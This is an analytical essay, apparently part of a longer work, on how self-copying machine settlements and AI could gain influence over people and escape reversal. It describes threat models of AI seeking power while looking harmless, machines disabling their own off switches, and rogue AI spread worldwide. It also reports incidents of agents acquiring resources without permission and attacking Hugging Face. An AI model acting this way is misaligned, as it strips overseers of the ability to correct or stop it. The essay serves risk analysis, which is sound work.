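| Goals | The software has long-term goals, more resources keep helping, and it has no stronger reason to stop | Capable agents on long tasks take only what they need, even when they could easily take more | Shortcuts in 5.1 per cent of runs by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues; power-seeking in 1.4 per cent of tasks by Azarm and colleagues; no clear sign of open-ended hoarding |
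| Selection | Machines or their software vary, copies inherit the differences, and controls miss some of those that favour growth | A settlement learns and copies itself for many generations without drifting towards growth | Calculations and comparisons with living things; no observed case in a settlement |
| Human demand | People keep wanting more and can get expansion approved | Buyers have enough, or owners and rival states agree on a limit and keep to it | Stated plans such as SpaceX's and experience of ordinary markets, but also cases in which demand levelled off or rivals accepted limits |

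## How growth turns into influence

A settlement could double every year and cross every boundary, yet leave people as free to make decisions as they were before. Premise 5 is that its size gives it influence over those decisions. People may come to depend on what the settlement produces, and on its own records when they judge it. It can use its income to buy goods, services and political support. While people rely on its supplies, they may also lose the skills and equipment they would need to replace it.

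### Power as the other side's dependence

People often speak of power as something a person or group has. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated it as a property of the relationship between two parties, A and B:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B depends on A more if B badly wants something A can provide, and less if B could easily get it elsewhere. Anything B would have to give up to go elsewhere counts as part of the difficulty.

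A's size does not appear in the equation. A small plant that made all of a country's insulin would have more power over that country than a huge one that made a tenth of its gravel.

Dependence usually runs both ways. A region might need a settlement's electricity while the settlement needs the region's spare parts. Emerson called the difference between their power over each other the power advantage. The more a settlement can make for itself, the less it needs from people, so closure matters to premise 5 as well as to premise 1. Moonbeam's colony, which needs no goods from Earth, is the extreme case.

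Emerson defined A's power over B as the resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. His actors are people and groups who make demands on one another. A settlement's software might make no demands, but the settlement still has influence, in the sense used here, if officials think ahead and decide differently because they depend on it. For example, a government that gets most of its electricity from a settlement may approve a lease it would otherwise have refused, even though nobody threatened it.

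Emerson also derived four ways to restore the balance. The region could use less electricity or build other power stations. It could make the settlement need the region more, perhaps by becoming a valued supplier of some part. Or it could join forces with the settlement's other customers, so that the settlement could not sell to someone else instead.

He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. People who once cared about their farmland might decide that cheap electricity was worth losing it. They would feel better about each new lease but remain just as dependent.

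### What a month's shutdown would cost

Each month, a hypothetical region of four million people produces $20 billion of goods and services and uses 2,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Power stations not run by the settlement can raise their output by 10 per cent of the region's demand, and their electricity costs 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the settlement's. Each kilowatt-hour these stations can't replace costs $10 in lost production, which is the region's production divided by its electricity use.

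| | Settlement supplies 5% | Settlement supplies 60% | 60%, with enough old plants kept ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity lost (GWh) | 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Replaced by other plants (GWh) | 100 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Not replaced (GWh) | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cost of the month | $20 million | about $10 billion | $240 million |
| Cost per person | $5 | about $2,500 | $60 |

The settlement's share rises 12-fold between the first case and the second, but the production lost in a shutdown rises about 500-fold, because the region runs out of spare capacity. At 5 per cent, the government could order a shutdown just to inspect the site. A shutdown at 60 per cent would halve the month's production, so the government would need a very good reason to order one, even if it still had the means.

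The $10 figure is the weakest assumption. If the region could ration electricity so that only the least valuable uses stopped, the loss might be $2 per kilowatt-hour. The month would then cost about $2 billion, still 100 times as much as in the first case. If water pumps and hospitals failed, people would die and the cost would be far higher than the table shows.

The last column shows that a large share need not mean great dependence. Replacing the missing 1,000 gigawatt-hours would take about 1.4 million kilowatts of standby plant. At $50 per kilowatt a year, keeping it ready would cost the region about $70 million a year. That would be worth paying if the chance of a month-long shutdown were above about 0.7 per cent a year. But the money would look wasted in every year without a shutdown, and a government short of cash would be tempted to close the plants.

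### Information, money and skills

The region's government would have to decide how much standby plant to keep and whether to let the settlement grow. If the only detailed demand forecasts come from the settlement's software, and they show shortages unless the settlement expands, officials need their own forecasters to check this.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and is harder to apply to what people actually want, such as preventing crime. Christiano expects this gap to widen as AI improves, until automated police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. A settlement that people judged by its reported accidents could likewise improve its record by leaving some of them unreported.

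Selling 60 per cent of the region's electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would also earn the settlement about $1.15 billion a year. One per cent of that, $11.5 million, could pay for lobbying and advertising in a region of only four million people. The settlement's ordinary spending might win it more support than its lobbying. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of workers, service firms and others whose livelihoods depend on the growth of AI. The firms that fed the settlement's supervisors or fenced its land would have a similar reason to oppose a shutdown.

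People may lose their skills last. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people hand decisions to AI because it is faster, lose their ability to do the work, and then can no longer resist what the AI decides. In the invented region, the engineers who ran the old power stations would retire. After 20 years, the government might be able to buy new turbines but find few people to run them.

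The skills that matter in a machine-run settlement are the ones people need to check its work or do without it. People can lose other skills without losing power in the sense that concerns Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). Their example in *Who's in Charge?* is someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars.

### When institutions no longer need people

A single supplier can gain influence in all these ways while the rest of society works as usual. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time. Their argument, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* sets out as six claims, is as follows.

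1. Large social systems broadly serve human interests, despite wars, pollution and other failures.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and their need for human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely on AI in place of people will serve people less well.
4. AI will win many key roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this may widen the gap.
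5. When one system stops serving people, it can pull the others along, as rich companies have often swayed governments.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Companies need workers, and what those workers buy with their wages decides what companies make. If machines do the work, wages disappear and companies have less reason to produce what most people want. A state also needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so it has to keep enough of them on its side. If AI could do those jobs and generate the revenue to fund them, citizens would lose some of the bargaining power that won them representation.

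In the past, a group whose beliefs made its members stop working or having children tended to shrink, leaving fewer people who held those beliefs. Once machines do the work and produce most films, news and conversation, ideas that are bad for people could spread without that check.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employed many people could lobby for rules that suited machines, while the state could use AI to shape what citizens read and believe. Citizens would then find it harder to organise against either.

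In 80,000 Hours' account, AIs could gain influence without scheming. The first leaders to adopt AI would benefit, and their rivals would copy them. Later, a company's board might overrule its AI advisers and see the share price collapse because the advisers had the better strategy. The board would still be in charge but would have little reason to overrule the advisers again.

Countries that depend on oil offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by taxes on AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens. But neither lets its citizens choose their ruler, so the comparison still supports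 the claim about influence.

Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it became a democracy long before it found the oil, and its citizens have kept their political influence. This suggests that institutions that are strong before the money arrives can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades. However, Norway still needs its people to work, so its example does not show what would happen if the state did not need them at all.

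### Slow loss and sudden breakdown

Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe a single overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. In the paper's main scenario, manipulation, surveillance, security threats, economic disruption and loss of rights weaken society until a chain of failures causes it to collapse.

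Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, but one that need not end in collapse. In their account, institutions might run very efficiently while doing less and less for people. A region with a settlement could become too fragile to survive a long blackout, or it could have reliable electricity but no real choice about who supplied it.

Christiano described both a slow decline and a sudden end. In the slow decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", companies, police and lawmakers pursue measurable targets that drift away from what people want. People correct the targets for a while, until the systems become too complicated to understand. People may be getting richer throughout, so even well-informed people could disagree about whether anything is wrong.

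In the sudden part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They first gain it by being useful and looking harmless, because people reward this. The danger comes once society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and systems that had behaved well while people could replace them would have less reason to keep behaving well.

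Christiano added that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a larger remedy. In the invented region, operators who fixed every brief power cut within minutes would also remove the best argument for keeping the old plants.

Christiano described what might happen if developers failed to make AI want what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if developers succeeded, AI that faithfully served a company or ministry could still displace the people that organisation was supposed to serve. Their argument is more relevant to a settlement that works as its owners intended.

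### Objections and replies

#### People keep their property and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, accepts that wages could vanish but argues that people would not therefore lose economic power, because machines and companies would still have human owners, who would receive the income. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners' spending would also determine which films and news sold. A few people would probably hold most of the power, rather than everyone losing it.

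The post estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The post is a set of rough notes based on a couple of days' work, so the number is only a guess. But the reasoning fits settlements well, because a settlement that sells 60 per cent of a region's electricity normally has an owner, who gains whatever influence the region loses.

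One reply is that companies and government departments, rather than individuals, will deploy most AI. These organisations try to preserve themselves and serve people less faithfully than they seem to, so they might keep their power after their members have lost theirs. The critics answer that a few national leaders and company heads could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading and agree to change course. That answer is persuasive about this small elite but offers little to people outside it.

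Votes are the other safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax the AI economy and give money to those who lost their jobs. In the invented region, however, voters might elect a party that promised to shut the settlement down, and its ministers might then learn that a shutdown would mean losing half a month's production. Voters would have less influence over the settlement, even though their votes were still valid.

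*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes dependence from permanent disempowerment, which would require people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A region with standby plants, trained engineers and a working parliament could depend heavily on a settlement for years without being permanently disempowered.

#### AI could represent people

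*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that well-aligned AI could represent people in lawmaking that they lack the time or knowledge to follow. Laws might then reflect people's interests better than they do with only occasional elections. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

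Such representatives would be a good answer to the information problem, because every voter could have an assistant that checked the settlement's forecasts more thoroughly than any official does now. But an assistant cannot replace a power station, so the region would understand its dependence better but remain just as dependent. Representation would also need protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* itself predicts strong competitive pressure to replace human decision-making, and relies on the law to preserve whatever role people decide to keep.

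The critical post adds that half-aligned AI may not last. AI systems aligned well enough to help with safety research would help make their successors better aligned, while less aligned systems might sabotage that research, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. But the post also describes a world in which half-aligned AI persists. In that world, about 20 leading companies compete to sell AI, and most buyers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and fall behind. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected.

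#### Dependence is often mutual

A supplier that cuts off its customers loses its income. If the region bought most of the settlement's output, a shutdown would hurt both, and both would have a reason to compromise. Ordinary power companies rarely threaten to cut off cities to get what they want, partly for this reason and partly because governments would step in.

Emerson's theory supports the objection as long as the settlement needs something in return, such as the chips that SpaceX's planned lunar factories would import. The objection weakens as the settlement makes more of what it needs or gains more customers. If it sold equal amounts to ten regions and trade with one ended, it would lose a tenth of its sales, while that region might lose most of its electricity.

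#### People would notice and resist

Gradual change should also leave time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests postponing much of the work until the problem is easier to understand and powerful AI could help solve it. Christiano was less hopeful in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). He compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who had been given the world's work. People would eventually have no other way to get the work done, and almost all of these employees would oppose going back.

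Jedlička's main complaint is that these scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. In reality, people organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for limits on AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

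The point about countries is the stronger one. If one region banned settlements and kept its own power stations, it could sell electricity to its neighbours in an emergency and show them that they could manage without settlements. The machine-breakers are a less comforting example, since the power looms stayed. Job losses can unite people against a machine, but a settlement that made electricity cheaper would give most voters a reason to put up with it.

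### What researchers have measured

Most of this debate rests on reasoning and analogy. Sharma and colleagues made one of the first large measurements of a related problem. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations between the public and Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values.

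The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At close to that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases daily. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kind of user who gave feedback may have changed.

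Users also gave these conversations higher ratings than average. This may be the most relevant finding for premise 5, because it suggests that people can welcome help that weakens their judgment. In one of the researchers' examples, a resident who wants to save a forest from a plan to clear it asks an assistant to write a comment to the authorities, and the comment fails to express the resident's view. If thousands of residents did this when a settlement applied to expand, officials could learn little from the comments about what people wanted.

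The study covered one company's product and mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. It did not measure whether governments or companies had become less responsive to people. To test Kulveit and colleagues' argument better, researchers could compare places that rely on AI to different degrees and check whether governments and companies are less responsive to workers in places that need fewer of them.

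### The English East India Company

The East India Company began as a trading business and grew into a ruler. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and from 1613 it had a permanent trading post at Surat, in western India, with the Mughal emperor's permission. When it went to war with the empire in the 1680s, it lost, paid a fine and begged for its privileges back. At the time, it needed Indian goods far more than the emperor needed English customers.

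Seventy years later, the empire had weakened and the Company had its own army. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with the help of one of his commanders and of bankers who wanted him gone. In 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company could then fund further growth by using Indian taxes to buy Indian goods and pay Indian soldiers.

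Other rulers came to rely on the East India Company for defence. From 1798 the ruler of Hyderabad paid for Company troops and dismissed his own French-trained force. He gained protection but lost much of his ability to defend himself without the Company, just as a region that closes its old power stations loses much of its ability to do without an outside supplier.

The Company also gained influence in Britain. Many members of Parliament held its shares, and in 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Ministers and directors in London learned about India largely from the Company's own letters, which took about six months to arrive. In 1784 Parliament declared conquest in India repugnant to the nation's wishes, honour and policy, but within 20 years the Company's governor-general had conquered a large part of India.

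These events fit premise 5 closely, with the major exception that the Company won Bengal by force, during a period of war between Britain and France. Trade alone might never have given it a province. A settlement without weapons would have to rely much more on people's dependence on it. The Company is therefore better evidence that an organisation's influence can grow once it has some power than that commerce alone creates influence.

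The Company also needed people at every level. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. The following year Parliament transferred the Company's rule to the Crown. A settlement staffed by machines would have no soldiers or clerks who might refuse to serve, which could make it harder to stop.

Parliament could end the Company's rule because the Company's directors lived under British law and its charter came up for renewal every 20 years. Even so, it took Parliament 85 years to do so after passing the first major law to regulate the Company, in 1773. The change also did not return power to the Indians the Company had governed, who lived under the Crown for another 89 years.

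One dramatic case can mislead, since people remember the companies that became rulers. The Muscovy Company, chartered in 1555, also began with an English trade monopoly and privileges from a foreign monarch, but it never ruled anyone. In 1649 the tsar expelled its merchants from the Russian interior. Dutch merchants were already there and could buy the goods that the English no longer could.

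## When control has been lost

After a settlement has grown without permission and gained influence, people may still be able to reverse its expansion. Premise 6 is that they cannot do so without unacceptable losses, or that they could but will not. Whether this premise holds depends partly on what it means to lose control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that people could act on, either in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries.

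### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses the older wording. If people could get rid of a rogue settlement only by living without electricity for two years, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but hardly anyone would take it. Only the newer definition would count this as a loss of control.

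The newer definition comes with a footnote that restricts the discussion to "active" loss of control and sets aside the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same definition but applies it more widely, counting both overdependence on AI and people's inability to decide collectively to shut AI systems off as accidental loss of control. Two people could therefore use the same definition and still disagree about whether a region that can't do without a settlement has lost control of it.

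*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence could become unable to do its job, even though no AI was running the court.

On this view, control always depends on whose goals are in question and which ones. A region that reliably gets the cheap electricity it wants from a settlement but fails to keep its farmland would have control over only the first of those goals. One weakness of this definition is that if people gave up on the farmland and wanted only what the settlement would let them have, they would seem to be in control again. Chin and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring that people be able to change their goals.

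IST's warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. IST watches for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. It places an incident at Level 2 when the incident spreads from a test environment to real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same kind of behaviour. IST put the AI incidents of summer 2026 at that level because the agents in all of them had acquired resources without permission.

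The table applies the three approaches to the same cases. Only the Level 2 rating is IST's own, and the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chin and colleagues | IST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack Hugging Face in July 2026 | Not lost, because people regained control within days | Lost for a time by Hugging Face, but not by humanity | Level 2 |
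| A settlement obeys its owner, but a region that wants it gone can't afford to lose its electricity | Not lost, because the owner has control | Lost by the region, but not by the owner | Probably Level 0 |
| A lunar colony ignores all orders, but people could cheaply destroy it and do without its energy | Not lost, because regaining control would be cheap | Lost by those who built it to supply energy | Probably Level 5 |

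The second case would score lowest on IST's scale, which is designed to warn of dangerous behaviour by AI, because no machine is misbehaving. But it is the only one of the three in which people cannot reverse the expansion without unbearable losses, so only it would satisfy premise 6. A low score on the scale is therefore little evidence of whether people could do without the AI.

### Seeing, agreeing, acting and paying

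A more practical test is to ask whether the people who want an expansion reversed can see what is happening, agree on a response, carry it out, and bear the losses it causes. If they fail at any of these steps, the expansion will continue. If they had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step once they had managed the ones before it, they would have only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at all four.

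Seeing, agreeing and acting correspond roughly to the sensing, decision-making and intervention that make up what Chin and colleagues call a control loop. They add that whoever is in control needs enough capacity to deal with everything that might go wrong. Ten excellent inspectors, for example, might be able to oversee ten factories but not a thousand.

#### A hidden expansion

Suppose the software running an industrial zone rents warehouses in other cities through agents and shell companies, and fills them with machines. The owners don't know about this, though they could end it within a week, at little cost, by cancelling the leases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI. By that definition, the owners have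 lost control if the expansion could lead to catastrophe. By a definition based on the cost of recovery, they would still have control, even though they don't know they need to use it.

People also have to understand what they see. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to find out was who or what was behind the attack. Officials who noticed the warehouses would have a similar problem. They might suspect a criminal group, a foreign government or an ordinary company that valued its privacy, and each would call for a different response.

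#### A visible settlement that people need

When a settlement supplies most of a region's electricity, the obstacle to shutting it down is the harm of losing that supply. Everyone can see the settlement, and the government could send engineers to disconnect it. The prospect of losing the supply can also make agreement harder. Suppose ten regions shared the settlement's output and all had to consent to a shutdown. If each had a 90 per cent chance of consenting, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would consent would be about 35 per cent.

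This kind of loss need not be permanent. The region's need for electricity will not double every year, as the settlement's output may, and the region would never have to replace more electricity than it uses. If it paid for enough other power stations, it could end its dependence however large the settlement became.

#### Owners who refuse

Suppose the owners of a settlement know it has outgrown its permit and could easily shrink it, but prefer to keep it at its current size. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this isn't a loss of control, because the owners still have control. Gruetzemacher's category of being unable to decide collectively doesn't quite fit either, since the owners have decided.

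Premise 6 covers cases where people could reverse the expansion but will not, because a settlement that nobody will ever stop is permanent in practice. Read too broadly, it would count every unpopular factory as a loss of control. A reasonable limit is to include only cases where nobody else could overrule the owners without unacceptable losses. If a court could order the machines off and the police could enforce the order, the public would still have control, even if the government had so far chosen to do nothing. If the government depended on the owners for electricity, or had no way to reach the site, only the owners would still have control.

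### The point of no return

Let C be the critical size, beyond which people can no longer reverse the expansion at a cost they can bear. As before, a settlement that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(R/T) during a response that takes R years. If the response has no effect until it is complete, people must start while the settlement's size S satisfies

S ≤ C × 2^(−R/T).

The table shows the largest share of the critical size at which people can still start in time.

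| Time needed to respond | Settlement doubles every year | Settlement doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 50% | 6.25% |
| 3 months | 84% | 50% |

A response that takes R years must start at least R years before the settlement reaches its critical size, no matter how fast the settlement grows. The doubling time determines how small the settlement is at that point. Suppose a settlement becomes irreversible when it supplies 60 per cent of the electricity in a region of four million people, and a response takes three years. If the settlement doubles every year, people must start responding by the time it supplies 7.5 per cent. If it doubles every three months, they must start by the time it supplies about 0.015 per cent, roughly what 600 of the region's residents use.

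Persuading a government to treat such a small settlement as an emergency would be hard, and the government might well be right to refuse, since most small businesses never come to control a region's power supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policy. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act on limited evidence, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Fast growth makes this worse because most of the evidence arrives after the deadline for acting.

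People also take time to notice a settlement. If they first notice it at 1 per cent of its critical size, it has about 6.6 doublings left. That gives them 6.6 years to agree and act if it doubles every year, but only 20 months if it doubles every three months.

Nobody would know the critical size exactly, but this may matter less than it seems. An estimate that is double the true size puts the deadline only one doubling time too late. For a settlement that doubles every three months, even a tenfold error shifts the deadline by only about ten months. Building enough spare capacity to raise the critical size tenfold would likewise gain the region only about ten months, which is less than it would gain by responding a year faster.

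The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because people may be able to stop a settlement from growing long before they can dismantle it. Stock exchanges, similarly, halt trading within moments when prices fall too fast and work out what went wrong afterwards. If a government could freeze all new construction within a month, R would be one month, even if removing the unauthorised buildings took another ten years.

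If people cannot freeze the growth, they have to dismantle machines faster than the settlement builds them. A settlement that grows continuously and doubles every T years grows at a rate of ln 2 / T times its current size per year. If people could dismantle 10,000 tons of machinery a year, they could shrink a settlement that doubled every year only if it weighed less than about 14,400 tons. If it doubled every three months, the limit would be about 3,600 tons.

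### Could people just switch it off?

The most natural objection is that people could switch the machines off. In 1980, the NASA team suggested putting a counter in a self-copying factory's instructions to end all copying after a set number of generations. People on Earth could also send a signal over a special channel to cut the main power to one factory, a group of them, or all of them.

Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team expected this to be comparatively easy, because living things produce energy in every cell, whereas a factory produces it in one place and distributes it to the machines. The team's own design had a single solar canopy. But the study also describes the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea for a small robot with solar panels on its back. One or two of these, released in the Arizona desert, would copy themselves until they could generate a gigawatt. Since every robot would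 have its own power supply, no single switch could cut off power to them all. Moonbeam's colony, whose main task is to cover the Moon with solar panels, might be built in much the same way.

The team was more worried about machines of this kind. It thought self-copying machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons might become almost impossible to control once there were many of them. As one remedy, it considered building predator machines to take the others apart. It argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, as long as they destroyed machines much faster than the machines could copy themselves.

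This works only if the predators start early enough. Suppose people build ten predators a year and each dismantles 100 machines a year. If the machines double every year, the predators can eventually eliminate them only if fewer than about 2,100 exist when the first predators start work. If the machines double every three months, the limit is about 130. The team acknowledged that the predators would need controls too.

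#### A machine that protects its switch

The NASA team also asked what would be the simplest machine that could discover a disabling mechanism inside itself and get around it. The team concluded that the machine would at least have to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs, and rebuild or rewire its own parts. The team did not know whether these four abilities would be enough, and called for urgent research on the question.

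A settlement that keeps going without people would need much of this for ordinary maintenance. Its robots would have to find and replace one another's faulty parts, and a repair robot may treat a device that sometimes cuts the power as a fault. The team noted that omitting the device from the factory's plans would not necessarily protect it, because a machine could in principle copy itself by examining its own body instead of reading a description.

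The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three necessary conditions for loss of control: the AI must be able to remove its off switch, have a tendency to do so, and be in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting is more dangerous if the AI works with critical systems, has many ways to affect the world, and can act without asking permission. A machine-run settlement would have all three by design, since its software would run power plants, direct robots and make purchases.

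Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. Some think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the report, existing systems were not yet capable enough in February 2026, partly because they could not work on their own for long periods, but the length of task they could manage was increasing rapidly.

People might also be unwilling to use a working off switch. Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether Americans could have unplugged all their computers in 1980, or the Social Security Administration. They answer that giving up a technology is difficult, and often unwise, once society has changed around it. They also don't assume that people should keep ultimate control over their machines.

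#### Software that has spread around the world

A network of software agents has no single power supply that people could cut to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States could use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world or was about to. He assumed that the AI could survive without human maintenance and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

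The most drastic option was to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses would destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

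Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also hard to achieve. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The government could instead try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but many of those companies are outside the United States.

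Cutting the internet's physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thought that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables would disrupt most traffic. But private and satellite links would remain. Any of these measures would slow the AI's spread without removing it, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet.

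The last option was to fight the AI with other software. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another kind would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a program able to beat the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

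Vermeer concluded that none of the three was likely to be reliable, though he thought software had the best chance. He put more hope in preventing such a crisis and in countries planning a joint response beforehand. Gruetzemacher adds that containing an AI is not enough, because it may have left dormant copies on other devices that could start spreading again as soon as people restore the power and the networks.

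These findings support premise 6, but only for an extreme case. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they could not reach the whole world. He wrote that such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if people could identify specific targets.

#### Practising a response

IST tested how people might handle a smaller emergency in tabletop exercises in April and June 2025. Under time pressure, participants talked through a fictional loss of control at a leading AI company. IST concluded that existing ways of monitoring and responding lagged well behind what current and upcoming AI systems could do.

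Exercises like these are useful for showing that nobody has a plan or knows who is in charge, but they are a poor guide to whether a real response would work, because the organisers decide what the AI does next. The attack on Hugging Face a year later partly supported IST's conclusions. Early warnings led to no effective action, but once people understood what was happening, they stopped the agents in days rather than years.

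### A site that cannot hide or move

A physical settlement is in some ways much easier to deal with than software because it has a fixed location. NASA's 100-ton lunar factory would have covered a disc 120 metres across, and an orbiter that has circled the Moon since 2009 takes pictures in which each pixel covers about half a metre. A large factory also gives off heat, which could be detected even if the factory sent false reports. Inspectors would know where to go, engineers could look for its power cables, and an air force could attack it as a last resort.

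A damaged settlement would also be harder to rebuild than a damaged software network. If people destroyed 99.9 per cent of a software network, a single surviving copy with money to rent computers could start again, and the network would regain its former size after about ten doublings. If people destroyed 99.9 per cent of a 100,000-ton settlement, the remaining 100 tons would weigh as much as NASA's seed but would probably be a random collection of diggers, pipes and furnace parts. The settlement could regrow only if those machines happened to be able to make all of one another's parts.

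This is a strong objection to premise 6 for a single site that people can reach and do without. It is weaker if the settlement consists of hundreds of sites in countries that distrust one another, or if copies of its software elsewhere could take over other machines. Distance can also weaken it. A spacecraft can reach the Moon in about three days, but a mission to disable a factory there could take years to prepare. Governments could accept that delay if Earth did not yet rely on the colony for energy and the colony grew slowly enough.

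Even when people know where a settlement is, they may not agree to close it, and they may have no replacement for what it supplies. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, people around the world knew where the plant was and what it could do. Engineers knew how to turn off the three undamaged reactors on the site, but the Soviet Union, and then Ukraine, needed the electricity. The last of the three did not close until December 2000, after years of negotiation with Western governments over who would pay.

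## Who ends up with the power

Once people can no longer reverse a settlement's growth, someone or something else decides what it does next. Suppose the settlement that supplies 60 per cent of a region's electricity expands again, although most people in the region oppose it. Perhaps its software no longer follows human instructions, so nobody could have stopped it. Perhaps its owner could have stopped it but chose not to. Or perhaps the region buys its electricity from ten companies, and each expands the settlement it controls to avoid losing customers to the other nine. In that case, nobody controls how much land the ten settlements take in total.

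Perfectly obedient software would keep machines from taking the decision away from people, but it would not limit the ten companies, whose settlements already obey them. David Duvenaud, who helped develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems faithfully served particular people or groups, civilisation might still drift towards outcomes that nobody wants, such as "growth for growth's sake".

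Obedience could also make it easier for a few people to take power. Human engineers might refuse an owner's order to cut off a city that had voted against him, but a perfectly obedient settlement would carry it out.

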